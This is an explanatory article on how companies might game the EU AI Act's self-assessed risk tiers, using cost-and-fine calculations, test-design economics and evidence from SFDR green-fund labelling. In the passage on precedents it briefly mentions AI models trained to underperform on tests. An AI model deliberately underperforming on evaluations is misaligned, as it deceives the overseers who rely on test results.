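# Gaming of risk-tier classifications in AI regulation

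## What risk tiers are and how a label can be gamed

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly sort AI products into legal categories, called risk tiers, by the harm they could do, and attach heavier duties to the more dangerous ones. Under the European Union's AI Act, the first comprehensive law of this kind, software that ranks job applicants falls in a tier with duties on testing, documentation and human supervision, while a spam filter falls in a tier with none. Under the Act, the company that will bear the duties usually decides which tier its product belongs in. This self-classification spares regulators from examining every product before it goes on sale, but it also lets a company pick a tier because it costs less to comply with. Gaming, or strategic labelling, means choosing or engineering a label for its legal or commercial benefit when the substance of the product does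 not match it.

The AI Act's heaviest duties do not apply until the end of 2027, so there is little direct evidence of how firms respond to them. Much of the evidence on how companies behave when they choose their own category comes from two older EU schemes, which classify green business activities and green investment funds.

### The tiers of the AI Act

*Artificial intelligence act*, the Council of the EU's public guide to the law, describes a pyramid of four risk levels for AI systems, from banned uses at the top to unregulated ones at the base. A system's level depends on the risk of its use. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have a separate track, with duties that depend on their capabilities.

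| Tier | Typical contents | Consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work or school | Ban | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| High-risk, by listed use (Annex III) | CV sorting, exam scoring, credit scoring | Risk management, documentation, human oversight, conformity assessment | 2 December 2027 |
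| High-risk, by product (Annex I) | AI safety components in lifts or medical devices | As above | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency duties | Chatbots, generators of synthetic images or text | Disclosure that AI is involved | 2 August 2026, with four extra months for existing generators to mark their output |
| Unregulated | Spam filters, video games | None specific to the tier | – |
| General-purpose models | Large language models | Documentation and a copyright policy; more for models with "systemic risk" | 2 August 2025 |

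The two high-risk rows reflect separate legal tests. In the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation in May, the product test covers an AI system that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where EU product law requires a third-party conformity assessment. The other test covers systems whose use appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive areas such as employment, education and access to essential services.

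Both tests depend heavily on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider (the firm that puts the system on the market under its name) states in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. The same language model can be unregulated in a tool that summarises meetings and high-risk in a tool that ranks applicants. The provider classifies the system, and national market surveillance authorities supervise the classification. Article 6(3), the AI Act filter, also lets a provider declare that a system in a listed area is not high-risk.

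The dates in the table are recent because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for products. Legislators said they postponed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one of the required standards by October 2026.

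The amendment also clarified a grace period, which makes a system's obligations depend on when it was launched as well as on what it does. A system already on the market when the high-risk rules begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. If a provider sells one unit of a given type and model before that date, identical units sold later are also exempt. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A provider can therefore face lighter rules by launching early, although the advantage will not last long for software that is redesigned every few months.

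### The two green schemes

The EU Taxonomy, created by regulation in 2020, is a list of economic activities that count as environmentally sustainable. An activity qualifies if it contributes substantially to one of six environmental objectives, such as climate change mitigation, does no significant harm to the other five, respects minimum social safeguards and meets detailed technical criteria. Some criteria are numerical. For example, a geothermal power plant must emit less than 100 grams of CO₂ equivalent per kilowatt-hour over its life cycle. Companies covered by the reporting rules publish the percentage of their turnover and investment that qualifies, rather than receiving a grade.

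The Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation (SFDR) has applied to fund managers and other financial firms since March 2021. Article 8 sets disclosure duties for funds that promote environmental or social characteristics, and Article 9 for funds that have sustainable investment as their objective. These soon became known as light-green and dark-green funds. EU legislators wrote the two articles as disclosure rules, but managers and distributors used them as quality labels, and managers decided which article applied to their own funds. Those decisions are the closest thing to a large-scale trial of self-classification.

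### Avoidance, evasion and the ground between

A product can be in a lighter tier than an outsider would expect for different reasons, and a supervisor needs to distinguish them because they require different responses.

In lawful avoidance, a company changes the product along with its label. Suppose a company sells a writing assistant that can also rank CVs. It removes the ranking function, blocks attempts to recreate it, and excludes recruitment in its contracts, instructions and advertising. The assistant no longer falls under the recruitment entry in Annex III, and this serves the law's purpose because the product no longer supports the risky use.

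In unlawful evasion, a firm leaves its product unchanged and conceals this. The standard example is Volkswagen's "defeat devices", which lowered a car's emissions during official tests but not on the road.

Legal scholars use the term avoision for conduct between the two, which follows the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) applies the term to the AI Act. One of its examples relies on the Act's definition of an AI system, which excludes software that runs only on rules written by people. A recruitment firm could have a model score every CV in advance and store the scores in a table, then use a few hand-written rules to produce the shortlist from the table. The firm could argue that the product is conventional software, though the model's errors and biases would still affect applicants.

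Providers can also misclassify a system without intending to. The Act's product test depends on whether the AI is a "safety component". In the 2026 amendment, European Union legislators conceded that the original definition was too unclear for providers to apply. The maker of software that schedules a lift's stops to shorten waiting times could have read it either way. The legislators worried that providers would label too much as high-risk. The amended text excludes systems used solely for purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Providers must still judge whether that exception applies.

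A supervisor who finds a wrong label cannot directly see whether the provider misread the definition or exploited it, since the documents may be identical either way. A provider accused of gaming will naturally claim to have misread the definition. Vague definitions make that claim credible, which is one reason clearer ones help enforcement even when they do not change anyone's tier.

Guidance can also move the line between exploiting a rule and breaking it. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission takes the position that a provider cannot keep a system out of the high-risk tier by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples or product positioning promote those uses. A firm that relied on such a clause could previously have called this clever drafting, but on the Commission's reading it has misclassified its system. The guidelines are not binding, however, and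 only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means.

### Three targets for avoision

Yew and colleagues group the tactics firms can use by whether they target the Act's scope, its exemptions or its categories.

A firm that targets scope argues that the Act does not apply to it. Besides using the rule-based wrapper, it might put a human reviewer between the model and the decision and claim that the system has no real autonomy, although people tend to over-rely on machine advice and pass on its mistakes. Or it might run the model outside the EU and have a person or a conventional program there turn the output into what EU customers receive. A recital partly covers this by extending the Act to foreign providers whose output is intended for use in the EU, but it is less clear what happens when a human decision abroad comes between the output and the customer. Yew and colleagues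 draw a parallel with seed producers who, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, used radiation and mutagenic chemicals to obtain similar plants outside the rules.

A firm can also accept that the Act covers its kind of AI but claim an exemption. The Act exempts systems and models developed solely for scientific research and does not clearly exclude commercial research, so a company could describe product development as research and later use the results in its products. The Act also exempts some software released under free and open-source licences, without defining that phrase precisely. A company might publish a model but withhold documentation or attach restrictive terms, a practice known as open-washing. The open-source exemption is of limited use for escaping a risk tier, because it does not cover prohibited or high-risk systems or those with transparency duties.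 It mainly benefits providers of general-purpose models below the systemic-risk level, who are freed from some documentation duties.

In the third group of tactics, a firm targets the categories within the Act to get lighter duties rather than escape them entirely. The relevant categories are the type of AI, its level of risk and the company's role.

Yew and colleagues illustrate the first with education, a listed high-risk area, where a developer could present a tutoring product as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools. The Commission's later draft guidelines partly address this by treating a system offered for every purpose, without a consistent exclusion of high-risk uses, as intended for those uses too. They leave open the position of a developer who supplies only the bare model and lets others build the system. Tactics aimed at the level of risk include training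 a model just under the computing threshold for systemic risk, or selecting the benchmarks on which it looks least capable.

A provider has far more duties than a deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A provider can state a narrow intended purpose, so that a customer who goes beyond it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The 2026 amendment obliges the original provider to give such a customer documentation and technical access. However, it exempts any provider who has clearly specified that the system must not be changed into a high-risk one, so a provider still benefits from a narrow statement. Deployers can adapt a high-risk system through prompts instead of further training, so that they can argue that they have made no "substantial modification" and have not become providers.

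All of this is conjecture about the AI Act, and Yew and colleagues present it as such. They listed tactics that complied with the letter of the Act, ran against its intent and made economic sense. They did not observe companies using these tactics, and they wrote in 2025 that there was little documentation of avoision under the Act. Much of their argument rests on precedents from other fields, some of which fit poorly. They compare abuse of the AI Act's research exemption to Japan's killing of about 330 whales a year under a research exemption, but the International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that Japan's Antarctic permits did not qualify. Defendants in American patent cases who stretched a research defence to cover money-making activities also lost. Volkswagen, which they mention alongside AI models trained to underperform on tests, broke the law. The precedents are good evidence that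 firms will try such tactics but weaker evidence that the tactics will remain lawful once a court examines them, and Yew and colleagues accept that judges may close off some of those on their list.

### What green finance can and cannot predict

The main limit of the comparison is that the incentives are opposite. Fund managers have reason to overclaim because investors want funds in a green category, while AI providers have reason to underclaim because the high-risk tier carries duties. Some AI companies also overclaim by selling human labour or simple rules as AI, which is known as "AI washing". Yew and colleagues call disguising AI as ordinary software "reverse AI washing".

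A fund goes in the ordinary category if its manager makes no claim, whereas an AI system in practice goes unregulated if its provider does nothing, so neglect looks the same as gaming. Overclaims are also public, since the manager advertises them and anyone with the list of holdings can test them, but an underclaim may leave no trace. A provider who uses the AI Act filter must still document its assessment and register the system in an EU database, but one who concludes that its system never fell within a listed area registers nothing.

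Supervisors also cannot count on customers to complain about a false label. A company that buys CV-ranking software may be content with a tier that is too low, because deployers of high-risk systems have duties as well, whereas an investor who paid for a falsely labelled green fund has reason to object. The applicants who bear the risk will rarely see the classification. The rates of mislabelling that researchers find in green finance are therefore a poor guide to the rates to expect under the AI Act, where more mislabelling is likely to go undetected.

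Firms do claim some favourable statuses, though, such as "open source", "scientific research" and, under the filter, "not high-risk", much as a manager claims a green category. Experience with green categories applies most directly to these statuses.

The SFDR and the AI Act give firms a similar choice. Under both, the firm makes the first decision about its category, based on phrases that careful readers can interpret differently, such as "promotes environmental characteristics" or "significant risk of harm". Neither law generally requires outside confirmation of the category before the firm can use it. Under both, a small change in description can make a large financial difference, and economists call the point where this happens a notch. Under the AI Act, a system whose stated purpose falls just short of Annex III has none of the high-risk duties, while one whose purpose just reaches it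 has all of them, even if the two could do nearly the same harm. How hard a firm works on the wording of that purpose depends on the size of the jump and the odds that somebody will check.

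## Working out what a firm gains from a lower tier

A provider tempted by a lighter tier can compare what the label saves with what it might cost. The comparison needs five quantities:

- C, the cost of meeting the stricter tier's duties
- V, the value of reaching the market sooner
- p, the chance that an authority catches the firm
- F, the penalty if it does
- R, the cost of changing the product or its description to fit the lighter tier

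On financial grounds alone, a firm underclassifies (claims a lighter tier than the law assigns) when C + V > pF + R.

The chance p is the chance that an authority checks the system, multiplied by the chance that it then shows the label is wrong. If it checks one system in five and would win half of the resulting disputes, p is 10%. When V and R are negligible, the firm breaks even at p = C/F and gains from gaming only if p is lower.

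### Why a jump in duties tempts firms near the boundary

High-risk duties apply all at once, so the boundary of the tier is a notch, a point where a provider's costs jump. Suppose the duties cost €40,000 and a provider can leave the tier by removing risky features, each of which costs €5,000 in lost sales and engineering to remove. A provider that has to remove one feature spends €5,000 to save €40,000. One that has to remove eight breaks even, and one that has to remove twelve complies instead. If each risky feature instead added €4,000 to the cost of the duties, no provider would gain by removing one.

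The same arithmetic applies to a firm that changes only its system's description. A firm near the line between tiers needs only a small change of wording, which costs less than a large one and is harder for an authority to prove wrong. A company that sells a CV-ranking tool as a spam filter could hardly defend the label, but one whose interview-notes tool also comments on a candidate's suitability has some grounds to argue for the lower tier. Gaming should therefore be most common among borderline systems, where economists would look for bunching, an excess of cases just on the favourable side of the line.

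### What the high-risk duties cost

Published estimates of C range from a few thousand euros to several hundred thousand. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026), a trade news article, attributes to the European Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system. The article does not name the Commission document, so the estimate is safer to use as an order of magnitude than as an official figure. According to Mills, it covers only systems already subject to product-safety and quality-management rules, and other systems cost more.

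The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal for the Digital Omnibus, puts the cost of documentation and information duties alone at about €8,000 per high-risk system. It also estimates that costs would be 34% higher without harmonised standards, the technical specifications that firms can follow to show compliance. Staff based this estimate on a survey of companies that had signed the AI Pact, a voluntary pledge to prepare early for the AI Act. The 34% matches an average that treats the 40% of respondents who gave no figure as expecting no increase. Excluding them gives about 57%. Late standards therefore raise the cost of compliance and, with it, the amount a firm saves by getting a lower risk classification.

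Most of the gap between low and high cost estimates comes from the quality management system, the documented procedures by which a company designs, tests and corrects its products. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation included hundreds of thousands of euros for this system in his estimate. Commission staff left it out, arguing that most companies making AI systems already had one. Axel Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, put the one-off cost at €400,000 or more and objected to the Commission's assumed hourly wage of €32, which industry considered too low. Yew and colleagues cite estimates of up to €400,000 per system, or up to 17% of development costs.

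The highest figures come from opponents of the rules. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, a Parliament Magazine article that argues for postponing the Act, gives initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000 for a company of 50 workers, then up to €150,000 a year. *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement from the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, mentions up to €600,000 in duplicated first-year costs for a typical small manufacturer. That figure concerned machinery makers facing two sets of safety assessments, an overlap the 2026 amendment removed, so it is of little use for estimating the costs of recruitment software.

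Much of the disagreement arises because people have different firms in mind. A medical device maker already runs a quality management system, so the low estimates may suit it. A start-up selling exam-scoring software probably has none. Many systems on the Annex III list come from firms like the start-up, for which €40,000 is probably too low. C is largest for firms with the least experience of product regulation.

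Relabelling, by contrast, can be very cheap. Commission staff estimated that registering in the EU database would take a company two and a half hours and cost about €100. A provider using the AI Act filter must also document its assessment, but it has few other costs.

### What the fines are

A provider that wrongly treats a high-risk system as unregulated breaches its duties under Article 16 of the Act. Article 99 sets the maximum fines, and the 2026 amendment did not change the amounts. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the amended Act, lists them. The maximum is a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for most companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs).

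| Breach | General ceiling | SME with €20 million turnover | Firm with €10 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | €35 million or 7% | €1.4 million | €700 million |
| Provider's or deployer's duties, including those for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% | €600,000 | €300 million |
| Misleading information to an authority | €7.5 million or 1% | €200,000 | €100 million |

The amendment extended the lower cap to small mid-caps, companies that have just outgrown SME status, except for banned practices. The jump in the maximum fine therefore now comes at a larger company size. A company with €140 million turnover faces a maximum fine of €4.2 million for a mislabelled system while it counts as a small mid-cap, and €15 million once it does not. Article 101 also sets the maximum for providers of general-purpose models at €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, but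 has no lower cap for small firms.

Authorities must weigh the gravity of the breach, the size of the company, whether it acted intentionally or negligently, and any financial benefit it gained. The financial benefit matters for deterrence. If an authority always fined firms ten times the compliance costs they had avoided, every firm would break even at a 10% chance of detection, whatever its size.

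### Two worked examples

A provider with €20 million turnover that saves €40,000 by mislabelling one system faces a maximum fine of €600,000. If V and R are zero, it breaks even at a 6.7% chance of detection, or 67% if actual fines are a tenth of the maximum. These figures overstate the incentive to mislabel, because a firm will normally also have to pay for compliance once an authority finds the false label. Adding that €40,000 to the penalty lowers the break-even chances to 6.3% and 40%, so the correction matters more when fines are low.

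For a provider with €10 billion turnover, the maximum is €300 million and the break-even chance is 0.013%, or one in 7,500. With fines at a tenth of the maximum it is one in 750. The results depend heavily on which cost estimate is right:

| Saving from the false label | SME, maximum fine | SME, a tenth of the maximum | €10 billion firm, maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| €8,000 | 1.3% | 13% | 0.003% |
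| €40,000 | 6.7% | 67% | 0.013% |
| €400,000 | 67% | No chance is high enough | 0.13% |
| €600,000 | 100% | No chance is high enough | 0.2% |

If the higher estimates are correct, the fine alone cannot deter the small provider at any realistic rate of inspection. The cap on the fine also falls with turnover. Below about €1.3 million in turnover, 3% is less than €40,000, so a start-up that was certain to be caught and fined the maximum would still be no worse off than if it had complied, unless it also had to pay for compliance afterwards. Legislators lowered the cap to keep small companies viable, but this also weakened deterrence. The threat of an order to withdraw the product probably does more to restrain such a firm, since an order could put a company with only one product out of business.

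Saving compliance costs would almost never justify gaming for the large firm, but avoiding a delay might. If a three-month delay costs it €25 million in profit, its break-even chance rises to 8.3% at the maximum fine and 83% at a tenth of that fine. An authority dealing with large companies should therefore worry most about products that companies are racing to release.

Turnover-based fines can be large relative to revenue from the product at issue. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, an article for a Washington think tank critical of the Act, notes that Microsoft's revenue in fiscal 2025 was $281.7 billion, against a projected $13 billion a year from AI. A 3% fine would be about $8.5 billion, nearly two-thirds of that AI revenue. Nagrath considers this unfair to diversified American companies, but it is useful for deterrence because such a company cannot write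 off the fine as a cost of selling the product. However, Article 99 also requires fines to be proportionate, and a firm may reasonably doubt that any authority would impose one near the maximum.

In 2026 the European Union added further sanctions for systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises directly, which include some built on general-purpose models. The Office can fine a firm that ignores its orders up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it does so, or about €1.4 million a day for the €10 billion company. It must also publish the names of firms it finds in breach. But it can close a case without a fine if the firm makes binding commitments to comply. A firm that expects to settle this way risks little more than having to comply late, even if the maximum fine is large.

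Yew and colleagues argue that heavy penalties also push firms towards avoision. In the inequality, this means spending more on R to reduce the chance of losing a dispute. If the large firm faces a 10% chance of inspection and the maximum fine, each percentage point off its chance of losing is worth €300,000, compared with €600 for the small firm. Raising fines without clarifying definitions may therefore lead firms, mainly large ones, to replace crude mislabelling with mislabelling that is easier to defend.

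### When the regulator can move the line

The inequality treats the boundary as fixed. Economists who study costly manipulation also model how a designer chooses the test, knowing that people will try to fake its inputs. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) model a regulator who wants to approve only compliant cases and an applicant who always wants approval. The applicant can secretly misstate its case, at a cost that rises with the size of the misstatement and can include expected fines and reputational damage. Their leading example is car emissions testing.

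Perez-Richet and Skreta propose setting the pass mark above the standard the regulator cares about. Suppose a light label is worth €40,000 and each point of exaggeration on some safety scale costs €10,000. The regulator sets the pass mark four points above the true standard. The provider of a system that falls short of the standard would have to spend more than €40,000 on exaggeration to pass, so it does not try. The provider of a system that meets the standard but misses the pass mark can exaggerate enough to pass for no more than the label is worth. Every system therefore ends up in the right tier. They call this productive falsification.

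The result weakens as faking becomes cheaper. Suppose each point costs €5,000 to fake and the scale ends six points above the standard. A provider just short of the standard can then fake a top score for €30,000. To deter it, the regulator has to give such systems a 25% chance of the light label even if the provider doesn't fake, which cuts the gain from faking to €30,000. If faking is cheaper still, the regulator must also reject some compliant systems. If faking is free, the test can be informative only if the regulator can detect falsification. Detection is most valuable where manipulation is cheap, and rewording an intended purpose is one of the cheapest forms of manipulation.

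These models don't change the firm's calculation, but they imply that legislators should draw the line for a lighter tier more strictly than the risk alone would justify. Under the stricter line, some safe providers must exaggerate to receive the label they deserve, and a law could hardly avoid this by assigning labels to borderline systems at random. The models also assume that providers are tested, whereas a provider that classifies itself and is never inspected has nothing to falsify.

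More testing is not always the remedy. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) studies an employer who tests a worker on probation while a bad worker can pay to imitate a good one. Because the employer has to deter imitation, she can test only so intensively, and she ends up either deciding correctly after a costly delay or deciding at once and risking a mistake. It also matters whether a firm responds to a test with fakery, such as rewriting its description, or with real improvement, such as removing the risky feature. In *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025), that difference determines whether a designer does better with simultaneous tests or with a sequence.

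### Errors, lawsuits and buyers

A higher fine does little to correct a firm that misreads the law, because the firm has not weighed the fine against the savings from a lower tier. In a consultation the Commission held in 2025, 52 AI developers named uncertainty about the Act's scope and rules as a major obstacle to compliance. Uncertainty also encourages large companies to overclassify and small ones to take the risk. If a system has a 1% chance of being high-risk and a 10% chance of inspection, the expected fine for the €10 billion firm is at most €300,000, so it is cheaper to spend the €40,000 and comply. The expected fine for the €20 million firm is at most €600, far less than the cost of complying.

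Civil liability can add to the penalty, and the ceilings in Article 99 do not limit what a court may award to a customer or a rejected applicant. Contracts can make such claims easier. Mills reports that customers increasingly ask AI suppliers for compliance warranties, so a false label could breach a contract as well as the Act.

Buyers may even prefer the stricter label. Mills describes procurement teams that treat a supplier's regulatory position as a reason to choose it, but gives no data on how common this is. Even a small effect can matter, because losing one contract worth €40,000 in profit cancels the €20 million provider's entire saving. Buyers who would take on deployer duties under the stricter label have reason to prefer the lower tier. Where enough customers will pay for the stricter label, the notch reverses and firms start to claim that label without having earned it.

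## Letting investment funds choose their own green category

Since March 2021, fund managers have had to decide whether each fund they sell in the EU is light green, dark green or neither. Managers make no green claim for funds in the last group, which fall under Article 6 of the SFDR, and only have to explain how they treat sustainability risks. Managers state the category in the fund's prospectus, and the data company Morningstar collects those statements for about 97% of the funds on sale. Researchers can therefore see which category a manager chose, when the manager changed it and what happened to the fund afterwards, but nobody has a comparable record for AI systems.

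### How a disclosure rule became a quality label

The two green articles only set out what a manager has to publish, but the duties grow with the fund's ambition, so the article numbers looked like grades and firms advertised them that way. *The Effects of Regulating Greenwashing* (Allcott, Egan and colleagues, 2026) quotes a warning from the EU's financial supervisors that firms had used the two articles as "quality labels" in marketing from the outset. The European Commission has since proposed replacing this practice with formal product categories.

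Rules on financial advice made the labels more valuable. According to Morningstar's *SFDR Article 8 and Article 9 Funds* (2022), from August 2022 advisers had to ask clients about their sustainability preferences and find products to match, such as funds with a minimum share of sustainable investments. In a shorter commentary, Morningstar (2022) said fund companies were under commercial pressure to get as many funds as possible to at least light green.

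The labels relied on a loose definition of sustainable investment. Under the SFDR, the investment must be in an economic activity that contributes to an environmental or social objective and does no significant harm to any other, and the company must have good governance. Badenhoop, Hackmann and colleagues (2023), in *Quo Vadis Sustainable Funds?*, point out that the law sets no minimum for the contribution. Firms make the assessment themselves and disclose their assumptions, and the European Commission confirmed this reading in April 2023. If a carmaker earns a tenth of its revenue from electric cars, a fund manager could count all of the holding as sustainable, a tenth of it, or none.

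Managers used this freedom, and in mid-2022 close to 40% of the dark-green funds that reported a target for sustainable investments set it below half of their portfolio. Only 2.3% set it above 90%. Among green funds that reported how much of their portfolio met the EU Taxonomy's criteria, 90% reported zero. Morningstar concluded that firms calculated these shares so differently that nobody could compare products directly.

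### Upgrades, then a retreat

Allcott and colleagues put the initial split of funds in March 2021 at about 7% dark green, 57% light green and 35% ordinary, though elsewhere in the same paper they give 5%, 50% and 45%. Light green is the largest category in both versions. Morningstar found a much smaller green share in the wider market in June 2022, even after a year of upgrades, with 4.1% of funds dark green, 31.3% light green and 64.6% ordinary. Morningstar treats funds with no stated category as ordinary, whereas Allcott and colleagues leave them out. Allcott and colleagues also fill gaps in the early data with the next category on record, which may credit some funds with a label their managers adopted later. Green funds tended to be larger, and they held 50.9% of the market's assets in June 2022.

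The counts below come from Morningstar's quarterly reviews, including *SFDR Article 8 and Article 9 Funds* (Bioy, Wang and Carabia, 2023) and *SFDR Article 8 and Article 9 Funds Q1 2023* (2023). EFAMA, the European fund managers' association, republished the figures for the third quarter of 2022.

| Period | Ordinary to light green | Dark green to light green |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2022 | 652 | 16 |
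| July to September 2022 | 315 | 41 |
| October 2022 to early January 2023 | 85 | 307 |
| Rest of the first quarter of 2023 | More than 260 | About 12 |

In the second quarter of 2022, 713 funds changed category and 696 of them moved up. The largest was Flossbach von Storch's Multiple Opportunities, with €24 billion in assets. It became light green after adopting what Morningstar called "very light exclusions" for weapons, tobacco and coal, along with a screen for serious breaches of United Nations principles. Other managers did more. Aviva's government bond fund, for example, assessed countries on 11 indicators covering matters such as inequality and press freedom, and ended up with the same label.

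The retreat from the dark-green category began in the summer of 2022, when the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, clarified what these funds could hold. The Commission had stated in 2021 that they could make only sustainable investments, and ESMA specified that the only exceptions were cash and assets used for hedging. Detailed disclosure standards took effect on 1 January 2023. They required managers of dark-green funds to state a minimum share of sustainable investments in a standard template before selling the fund, and later to report the actual share.

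Between the end of September 2022 and early January 2023, managers moved 307 funds with €175 billion in assets from dark to light green. That was 40% of all the money in dark-green funds. The French manager Amundi and the American manager BlackRock accounted for more than a third of the assets moved. Funds Europe's *€270bn of Article 9 ETF funds downgraded* (2023) later gave a higher total by adding two figures from Morningstar's *ESG Fund Downgrade Accelerates* (2023), €170.1 billion for the last quarter of 2022 and €99 billion for January. The sum probably counts some money twice, because the 307 funds already include those that moved in early January, and the 20 largest of these held about €58 billion. A later Morningstar review, *SFDR Article 8 and Article 9 Funds Q3 2023*, counts around 350 downgraded funds in total.

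Passive funds, which copy an index, made up 41% of the 307. Nearly all of them tracked climate benchmarks defined in EU law, which require a portfolio's carbon footprint to be at least 30% or 50% below the market's, depending on the benchmark. The managers explained that these indexes were not designed to hold only sustainable investments as the SFDR defines them. Some said they would return to dark green if regulators confirmed the benchmarks qualified. Norway's DNB kept the dark-green label while it waited for an answer, and Danske Invest seems to have done the same. For several months, funds following the same kind of index carried different labels because managers differed in how much legal risk they would accept.

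The funds that stayed dark green made stronger promises on average. By January 2023, 63% of them planned to hold more than 70% in sustainable investments, up from just over half the previous summer. Badenhoop and colleagues, who studied more than 12,000 funds sold by banks in Germany, also found that the share of sustainable investments in dark-green funds rose as weaker funds left. Even so, only 6.3% of dark-green funds committed in writing to 90% or more, although the Commission expected 100%. These commitments are minimums, so a fund may hold more than it promises.

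### What the labels did to money and portfolios

If the labels gave investors useful information, money should have moved towards the greener categories once the labels appeared. Allcott and colleagues tested this with monthly Morningstar data on 20,501 funds from February 2019 to December 2023. They measured a fund's flow as its asset growth minus its investment return. A fund that starts a month with €100 million, earns 2% and ends with €105 million has a flow of 3%.

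The difference-in-differences design compares the change in flows into green funds after March 2021 with the change in flows into ordinary funds over the same months. If monthly flows rose from 1% to 1.3% for dark-green funds and from 0.2% to 0.5% for ordinary ones, both would have risen by 0.3 points, and the method would attribute none of the increase to the label. The comparison covered the nine months before and the nine months after the rules took effect, and used 13,582 funds with complete records. It controlled for permanent differences between funds, for age and past returns, and for monthly swings in demand for each type of investment and for funds with a sustainability mandate.

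Neither green category had a detectable effect on fund inflows. Relative to ordinary funds, monthly inflows rose by 0.04 percentage points for light-green funds and fell by 0.06 for dark-green funds. The light-green estimate is fairly precise, but the dark-green one is less so because there were far fewer such funds. Its margin of error includes a gain of almost 0.3 points a month, about a fifth of the average inflow into dark-green funds.

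Portfolios also changed little. Allcott and colleagues started this comparison in February 2019, before the EU adopted the SFDR that November, because managers could have adjusted early. Relative to revenue, the carbon emissions of companies held by light-green funds fell about 8% more than those of companies held by ordinary funds. The decline seems to have begun before the EU announced the rules, and it is small compared with the differences between funds. Emissions in dark-green portfolios did not change. Environmental ratings rose slightly for dark-green funds, and carbon risk scores improved slightly for both groups.

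Allcott and colleagues think investors already had the information in the labels. Before the SFDR, 86% of the funds later classified as dark green had a sustainability mandate, compared with 0.3% of those later classified as ordinary. Even before the funds were labelled, the dark-green ones attracted money faster than the light-green ones, and the light-green ones faster than the ordinary ones.

Later reclassifications offered a second test, since a change of label gives investors news about a fund they already know. Allcott and colleagues compared funds that changed category once with funds that never did, over nine months on each side of the change. Neither upgrades nor downgrades had a detectable effect on flows, although the estimate for downgrades is too imprecise to rule out a loss of 0.3% of assets a month. Portfolio emissions rose by about 6% after a downgrade, though the rise began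 a few months before the label changed. Allcott and colleagues describe this rise as statistically insignificant, but it is significant at the 5% level in their regression results. Environmental and carbon risk scores did not change, so most managers who gave up a green label seem to have kept running much the same fund.

Low inflows into the dark-green category in early 2023 are consistent with this. When a manager moves a popular fund to light green, later investments in that fund count towards light green, so dark-green inflows can fall even if no investor has changed their mind.

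### An experiment with investors

In July 2024, Allcott and colleagues recruited 1,465 investors in 11 European countries to find out whether investors ignored the labels or failed to understand them. Each participant divided €1,000 between four funds, two ordinary, one light green and one dark green, without seeing any sustainability information. They then did the same with another set of four, this time seeing one of five combinations of the standard SFDR category, a simplified version with colours and short definitions, and Morningstar's one-to-five Globes rating for sustainability. Two randomly drawn participants had one of their choices carried out with real money.

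| Information shown | Change in share invested in dark green | Change in share invested in light or dark green |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFDR category | +1.3 points (not significant) | −0.7 points (not significant) |
| Simplified SFDR category | +10.1 points | +11.4 points |
| Morningstar Globes | +2.8 points | +6.6 points |

Only 23.5% of participants had heard of the SFDR, and only 42.3% of those knew that Article 9 was the greenest category. The participants were young, mostly male and well educated, so the wider public probably knows less. The design probably understates the effect of the standard label on its own, because every group had some sustainability information when choosing the second time. The estimate therefore depends on comparing people who saw only the Globes with people who saw both the Globes and the label. The large difference between the standard and simplified versions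 does not have this weakness, and it shows that investors responded to the category once they knew what it meant.

### Studies that found larger effects

Badenhoop and colleagues summarise several other studies that concluded the SFDR did affect where investors put their money. Becker, Martin and Walter (2022) found that the rules raised funds' sustainability scores and brought more money into green funds than into less sustainable ones. Ferriani (2023), Spaans and co-authors (2024) and Fabiani and co-authors (2025) also linked a higher label to larger inflows.

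Timing explains part of the disagreement. Emiris, Harris and Koulischer (2023) found that more money went into green funds in the months just after the rules began. Allcott and colleagues see the same gap, but they also see it before March 2021, so the label cannot have caused it. They have a weaker answer to Becker, Ferriani and Fabiani, whose designs are broadly similar. Allcott and colleagues use a slightly longer period, separate light from dark green and check month by month whether the groups were already diverging. Those choices are sensible, but it is unclear which one makes the effect disappear. Among share-based funds alone, Allcott and colleagues found a gain for light green of 0.2 points a month, on the edge of statistical significance. The effect on flows was therefore probably zero or small.

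The sharpest contrast is with *Does the EU sustainable finance disclosure regulation mitigate greenwashing?*, a University of Southampton study by Abouarab, Mishra and Wolfe (2025). They scored 1,245 actively managed share funds on a greenwashing index from 0 to 100, which rises when a fund takes in more money than usual without a matching effort to sell carbon-intensive holdings. After the SFDR, the index for dark-green funds fell by about 26 points relative to a comparison group, while the index for light-green funds barely moved. They also found that dark-green funds shifted their portfolios towards companies with lower emissions. Allcott and colleagues found almost the reverse, with a small decline in emissions for light-green funds and none for dark-green ones.

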